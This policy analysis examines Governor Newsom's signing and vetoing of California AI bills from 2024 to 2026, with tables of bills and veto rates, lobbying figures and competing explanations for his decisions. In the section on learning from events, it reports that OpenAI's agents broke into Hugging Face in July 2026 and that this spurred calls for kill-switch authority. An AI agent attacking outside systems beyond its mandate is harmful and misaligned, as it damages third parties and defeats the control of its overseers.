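Newsom said four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, but did not name them. CalMatters noted that Senator McNerney had proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations. SB 813 imposes no such obligation. Senator Becker, who wrote the law on marking AI-generated media, had proposed a bill on "pacing" AI development. Wiener will not vote on these bills because voters elected him to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation.

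Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reports and "real shutdown authority". His list does not include the cap on automated AI research, although he said he would adjust his plans where the evidence required it. He will also decide whether to call a special session in the new year, and his spokesperson did not immediately answer when CalMatters asked about it.

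## What explains the pattern across the bills

The table compares SB 1047 with the other main AI and data bills Newsom acted on from 2024 to 2026, and shows whether each applied based on a model's size or on how people use a system.

| Bill | Trigger | Main duties | Outcome | Stated objection | Narrower law signed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Size | Audits, shutdown, release ban, liability | Vetoed | Ignores use and misses small models | SB 53 (2025) |
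| AB 2286 (2024) | Use: driverless trucks | Ban without a human on board | Vetoed | The DMV was already writing rules | None, but DMV rules in 2026 |
| AB 3048 (2024) | Use: personal data | Opt-out setting | Vetoed | Developers should make design decisions | AB 566 (2025) |
| AB 2839 (2024) | Use: election deepfakes | Ban, liability | Signed | – | – |
| SB 942 (2024) | Use: AI-generated media, above a million users | Disclosure | Signed | – | – |
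| AB 2013 (2024) | Neither: all generative AI | Disclosure | Signed | – | – |
| SB 7 (2025) | Use: decisions about workers | Disclosure, human review, partial ban | Vetoed | Unfocused notices, broad restrictions | SB 947 (2026) |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Use: children's chatbots | Conditional ban, liability | Vetoed | Might keep minors off chatbots entirely | SB 1119 (2026), which added audits |
| SB 11 (2025) | Use: digital replicas | Disclosure | Vetoed | A warning might not deter anyone | None |
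| SB 243 (2025) | Use: companion chatbots | Disclosure, suicide protocol, liability | Signed | – | – |
| SB 53 (2025) | Size, plus revenue for most duties | Disclosure, incident reports | Signed | – | – |
| SB 903 (2026) | Use: psychotherapy | Partial ban, consent, human approval | Vetoed | Would affect legitimate clinical tools | None |
| AB 2575 (2026) | Use: clinical software | Worker protection, liability | Vetoed | Labor Commissioner lacks medical expertise | None |
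| AB 1542 (2026) | Use: sensitive data | Ban on sales | Vetoed | A "categorical ban" goes too far | None |

Newsom signed later versions of four of the six vetoed bills from 2024 and 2025 in the table, about a year after each veto. His vetoes have therefore often meant a delay and, in most cases, a lighter law.

### How often Newsom vetoed AI bills

A governor who particularly disliked AI regulation would be expected to veto AI bills more often than other bills. Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025) puts Newsom's overall veto rate at 15.7 percent in 2024 and 13.4 percent in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 15 percent. KALW's *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term* reports that he signed 1,040 bills and vetoed 120 in 2026, which works out to a veto rate of 10.3 percent.

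MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, published comparable counts of AI bills in *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* and *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025). The 2026 figure comes from the National Law Review and includes privacy bills.

| Year | All bills vetoed | AI bills vetoed | AI vetoes expected at the general rate |
|---|---|---|---|
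| 2024 | 189 of 1,206 (15.7%) | 5 of 23 (21.7%) | 3.6 |
| 2025 | 123 of 917 (13.4%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1.6 |
| 2026 | 120 of 1,160 (10.3%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 2.6 |
| Total | 432 of 3,283 (13.2%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 7.8 |

Newsom vetoed 11 of these bills, compared with about eight expected at his usual veto rate. If he treated AI bills like all others, he would veto 11 or more about one time in seven by chance. The difference is therefore too small to show that he was harder on AI bills.

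The comparison also depends on which bills one counts. LAist's *Gavin Newsom vetoed 1 of every 5 bills in front of him* (2024) found that he vetoed about 18 percent of the bills he acted on after the 2024 session ended. This is probably the fairer benchmark because most AI bills arrived late. At that rate, one would expect about four vetoes in MultiState's list instead of 3.6. The law firm blog Byte Back (2024) tracked only ten privacy and AI bills that year, and he vetoed three. Foley & Lardner (2024) counted 38 AI-related bills on his desk. Five vetoes out of 38 would be 13 percent, although the longer list may well contain more than five. EPIC's 2025 roundup, which also covers social media and health privacy, lists 19 signed bills and six vetoes, or 24 percent vetoed.

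All of these lists give SB 1047 the same weight as a bill that asks a commission to consider AI literacy. The National Law Review also chose its 25 bills because it considered them major.

The veto rate's most serious limitation is that it leaves out what happened before a bill reached the governor. A governor whose staff persuaded lawmakers to weaken every bill in advance could have a veto rate of zero. AB 2930, the 2024 bill on automated decisions, never reached Newsom. It drew opposition from nearly 100 companies, including Pfizer, the health insurer Blue Shield of California and the dating company Bumble, KQED reported. In 2025, lawmakers considered six bills on algorithmic pricing and Newsom signed one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulated Big Tech, but just barely* (2025).

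The low rate in 2026 does not mean that lawmakers had become more selective about which bills they passed. Chris Micheli, the expert on the legislature, told CBS News that 63 percent of the bills introduced reached Newsom, compared with an average of about 45 percent over three decades. Lawmakers may still have softened the bills they sent him.

### A preference for regulating uses

If Newsom had a settled preference for regulating AI by how it is used, we would expect him to veto bills that apply based on a model's size and sign most others. The 2024 record seems to fit. MultiState observed that the bills he signed that year focused on the use and conduct of AI, while SB 1047 focused on models.

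Newsom's record over three years fits the veto message poorly. Only two of the 60 bills counted above set a threshold based on training computation, and he vetoed one and signed the other. He vetoed ten of the remaining 58, or 17 percent, which is slightly above his veto rate for bills in general. The mix of bills he signed mostly reflects what the legislature sent him.

For example, in 2024 Newsom vetoed two bills that regulated particular government uses of AI, regardless of the size of the model. SB 892 would have barred state agencies from using automated decision tools until the state had written a standard for buying them. SB 1220 would have stopped state and local governments from contracting with call centres whose AI eliminated jobs or workers' core tasks.

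### A dislike of broad duties and cost

Newsom may instead dislike broad or expensive duties of any kind. If so, he would be expected to sign the lighter of two bills on the same subject, and to sign narrower versions of bills he had vetoed. He has done both repeatedly. On the same day in October 2025, for example, he signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter AB 1064.

Newsom again chose a study over a requirement on data centres that year. He vetoed AB 93, which would have made data centres disclose their water use. According to EPIC, he was reluctant to impose "rigid reporting requirements" before he understood the full impact on businesses and their customers. He signed SB 57, which has a state commission study how data centres affect the power grid. The comparison is rough because the bills concern different resources.

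The changes lawmakers made after each veto are a better test of Newsom's stated objections. SB 947 dropped the notices and the limit on customer ratings that he had criticised in SB 7, and SB 1119 dropped the condition that he feared would keep children off chatbots. In both cases, his stated objection matches what had to change.

SB 53, which Newsom signed, kept the computation threshold that had been his main objection to SB 1047. It dropped that bill's heaviest duties, though he had not specifically criticised any of them. His complaint about "stringent standards" was probably a better guide to what he would sign than his complaint about model size.

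The pattern may not be peculiar to Newsom, since other states saw something similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones, close to what companies already do, became law. New York's frontier law lost its compulsory outside evaluations before the governor signed it, just as SB 53 lost its audits. Illinois kept its audit requirement, which may have been easier because the state has far fewer frontier developers to upset.

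This explanation has weaknesses too. Almost any bill is too broad for somebody, so a governor can give this reason whatever his real one is. Newsom also accepted some heavy duties, including SB 1119's audits and a four-year ban on toys with chatbots. He rejected SB 11's warning label because it might not work, though it would have cost little. A general dislike of burdens also does not explain why he accepted more of them in 2026 than in 2024.

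### What companies spent on lobbying

If industry pressure determined Newsom's decisions, he would have vetoed the bills that technology companies fought hardest. The companies spent heavily, but their spending figures are weaker evidence about individual bills than they seem.

Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Google then reported more than $10.7 million for July to September, the highest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in the last days of that quarter, but CalMatters found that nearly $10 million of Google's total went to two associations, which spent about as much on a media campaign against bills that would have made technology companies pay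 for journalism. California does not require lobbyists' employers to report spending by bill, so outsiders cannot tell how much Google spent on SB 1047.

OpenAI, one of the bill's best-known opponents, spent nearly $140,000 on lobbying in California in 2024, its first year doing so. In 2025, it spent more than $155,000 and Anthropic spent more than $200,000. These figures come from a CalMatters analysis published by Piedmont Exedra as *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

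Trade groups and older companies spent much more. From January to September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce reported spending $11.48 million and Meta $4.13 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws*. Meta's total includes $3.1 million it paid to the Chamber, so adding the two figures would count that money twice.

AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into state politics in 2025, including campaign contributions and donations. That was about as much as the oil and gas industry. Roughly half was a single transfer from Meta to its own committee, which supports candidates who want fewer AI rules. Newsom could not run for governor again, so this money probably worried legislators more than him. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that even lawmakers who receive nothing see the "war chest"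 and worry that a company will spend it against them.

Meta also donated $1,245,000 to nonprofits at the request of California officials, including Newsom and legislators of both parties. Newsom's spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, replied that such payments are public and do not influence the governor's decisions.

### Threats to leave California

Companies also warned that regulation would drive business away. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that SB 1047 would lead the state's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave". Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. He also pointed out that the bill applied to any company operating in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

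In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce ran a campaign warning that overregulation could cost the state's economy billions. OpenAI's Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that a liability regime might push startups out of California. He asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, and to exempt smaller companies from the heavier requirements.

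SB 53, which Newsom signed seven weeks later, gave OpenAI part of what it had asked for through its revenue test and its provision on federal incident-reporting standards. But it does not exempt companies that sign the European code. The overlap does not show that the letter caused either provision, and the July version of the bill already included a revenue test.

At least one official considered the risk of relocation. Attorney General Rob Bonta decided not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring partly because the company promised to stay in California, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Newsom did not mention relocation in the SB 1047 letter, though he opened it by saying how many leading AI companies California had.

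### Did the pressure cause the vetoes?

Bills that companies lobby against heavily would be vetoed more often even if lobbying had no effect. Companies spend most against the bills that would cost them most, and a governor who worries about costs would tend to veto those bills. Evidence that lobbying matters has to come from cases where industry opposed a bill that would burden it little or supported one that would burden it heavily, or where Newsom changed his position after hearing from companies.

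Industry opposition was neither sufficient nor necessary for a veto. Newsom signed several bills over industry's objections, including SB 947, which the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to, and the audit bill SB 813, which technology trade groups opposed. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which restricts "addictive" feeds for minors, over opposition from the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress. He vetoed SB 903, on psychotherapy, even though the Senate had passed it unanimously.

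But most of the contested bills he signed had already lost provisions that companies disliked. SB 53 lost its audit requirement, and SB 947 stopped covering contractors such as Uber drivers. Common Sense Media withdrew its support for SB 243 because it thought industry had weakened the bill. The group's chief executive called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", while OpenAI praised it, according to WIND's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. So industry pressure seems to explain what was in the bills better than it explains which ones Newsom signed.

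SB 1047 may be an exception, because there is some direct evidence of how Newsom decided. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had watched two leaders in the field argue backstage at the Dreamforce conference over whether he should sign the bill. He described it as one where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". This suggests that access to him mattered, though he did not say who the last person was.

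Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names some people who had that access. It says Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, and that the investor Ron Conway, who owned stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Conway was also one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. These connections make influence plausible, but they don't show that Newsom would have signed the bill without them.

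### The case for the governor's balance

Newsom's defenders say he already wanted to protect the industry. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto to Pluribus News, saying that Newsom watched the whole state economy and saw technology as its "crown jewel". His colleague Todd O'Boyle told the Los Angeles Times that many of the governor's constituents work in technology and that the industry's taxes help pay for California's social safety net. A governor who thinks this way can reject an expensive bill out of concern for schools and health care, without thinking about donors.

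Union leader Lorena Gonzalez thought Newsom believed that even smart regulation gets in the way of moving fast. Dee Dee Myers, who directs the state's business development office, replied that he wanted regulation that balanced different interests, and that nobody elsewhere in the country would accuse California of regulating too little. Myers is right about the volume of legislation. O'Boyle also denied that Newsom was too close to the industry, but his group represents Meta, Google and Apple, which have an interest in that denial.

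Micheli gave a more detached account, telling CBS News that Newsom has often had to keep a legislature run by his own party in check. Newsom's veto rates partly support this, since he also blocked hundreds of bills unrelated to AI.

The defence explains his general approach better than his particular decisions, because a commitment to balance does not determine where the balance lies. For instance, it cannot explain why Newsom rejected a requirement for browsers to include a privacy setting in 2024 but accepted one a year later.

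### National ambitions

Newsom's critics also suspected that he vetoed SB 1047 to keep wealthy supporters for a presidential campaign. KQED reported in 2024 that some people wondered if he was reluctant to make enemies in the tech industry, but thought his ambitions were on hold while Kamala Harris was running.

By 2026 Newsom's incentives had changed. In February, union leaders from Nevada and other states with early Democratic primaries said he would have to be tougher on AI if he wanted their support in 2028 (Bloomberg Government, *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI*, 2026). Iowa's union president warned that voters there would ask about his record (Piedmont Exedra, *'Be on the right side of history'*, 2026). The unions' priorities in California included SB 947.

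Newsom's language moved in their direction. In May he predicted that resentment over billionaires and AI's threat to jobs would dominate the 2026 and 2028 elections (Russell, *Newsom says AI resentment to dominate future elections*). The same month he signed an order telling state agencies to prepare workers and small businesses for disruption by AI (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*, 2026). Stocktonia described this populism as new for him and noted that he kept his ties to wealthy technology donors. He also opposed a proposed tax on billionaires.

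In September he signed SB 947 and two other laws protecting workers. When reporters asked that day whether he had set a deadline for deciding on a presidential run, he said "that moment will arrive when it arrives", CBS News reported. He had recently said he would not run if Harris did.

The timing fits, but SB 947 had by then dropped everything he specifically disliked about SB 7, so he might have signed it without any pressure from Iowa or Nevada. A bigger problem is that ambition can explain opposite decisions, since a veto can be read as courting donors and a signature as courting voters. The explanation can be tested only where the popular choice is clear, and it does not do especially well there. A governor seeking applause could easily have signed SB 903, and a ban on selling people's health and location data would probably have pleased many voters too.

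Responding to voters is also part of an elected official's job. Even if the unions did change his mind, his concern about AI and work could still be sincere.

### Learning from reports and events

The remaining explanation is that Newsom changed his position in response to new evidence. If so, his position should have shifted after the evidence appeared and in the direction it supported.

The return of the kill switch is the best evidence for this. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, concluded that the idea had lost traction after SB 1047 and that none of the newer bills it examined in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included one. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September Newsom asked his agencies how California could require a kill switch. The attacks explain his interest in shutting down frontier models more readily than the unions' campaign, which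 was about jobs and workplaces.

Others were also changing their minds. According to CSIS, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April, even the Trump administration briefly considered reviewing the most capable systems before release, though it settled for a voluntary scheme. Newsom may have been responding to a general change of mood as much as to the evidence. He was also about to leave office, so his successor would face most of the political consequences of enforcing what he proposed.

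Events seem to have influenced Newsom more than reports did. His expert group called independent risk assessment essential in June 2025, but three months later he signed SB 53, which did not require it. He did not ask for mandatory outside evaluators until September 2026, after the attacks. On SB 947, he did not wait for the results of the privacy rules he had told lawmakers to study first.

Newsom's dislike of heavy duties explains more of his individual decisions than the other explanations do. Events help explain why he accepted heavier duties in 2026. Industry pressure probably had much of its effect before bills reached him. The evidence on his ambitions fits too many interpretations to support a firm conclusion.

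### "Real harms" as a reason for the veto

In the SB 1047 letter, Newsom contrasted the bill with laws on "specific, known risks" and said he wanted to protect the public from "real threats". Opponents such as Zoe Lofgren had likewise complained that the bill neglected harms people were already suffering. If Newsom gave priority to documented harms, he should have been more likely to sign bills about them than bills about possible harms.

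Bills that responded to harms that had already occurred did not do noticeably better. AB 1064 followed the deaths of teenagers, and SB 7 followed cases of software penalising workers unfairly. Newsom vetoed both, though he accepted in his veto messages that the harm was real. He also vetoed SB 274, which would have made police delete most licence-plate records after 60 days. Officers had illegally shared such data with federal or out-of-state authorities more than 100 times, according to EPIC, but he feared that deletion could hinder investigations such as searches for missing people. He also vetoed SB 771, which would have made social media companies liable when their algorithms promoted content that violated civil rights laws. He called the bill "premature" and wanted to know first whether existing law was sufficient.

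The amount of evidence for a harm does not distinguish the bills Newsom signed from those he vetoed. He signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophes that had not happened, and banned toys with chatbots before there was much evidence about them.

A more defensible version of the argument is that the state should impose its heaviest duties only for harms that are already visible. This version does not fit 2025, when Newsom rejected the stronger bills on chatbots and work and signed only the milder chatbot bill. It fits 2026 better, because he accepted audits for chatbots after the children's deaths and sought tougher rules for frontier developers after the July attacks.

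Even so, documented harms were a weak reason to reject SB 1047, because a state can pass laws on both documented harms and harms that haven't happened yet. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 within two weeks of each other in 2025. Waiting for visible harm also works only if a small accident comes before a large one. The Hugging Face attack gave California that kind of warning, with no known deaths, but there might be no such warning before an attack with a biological weapon.
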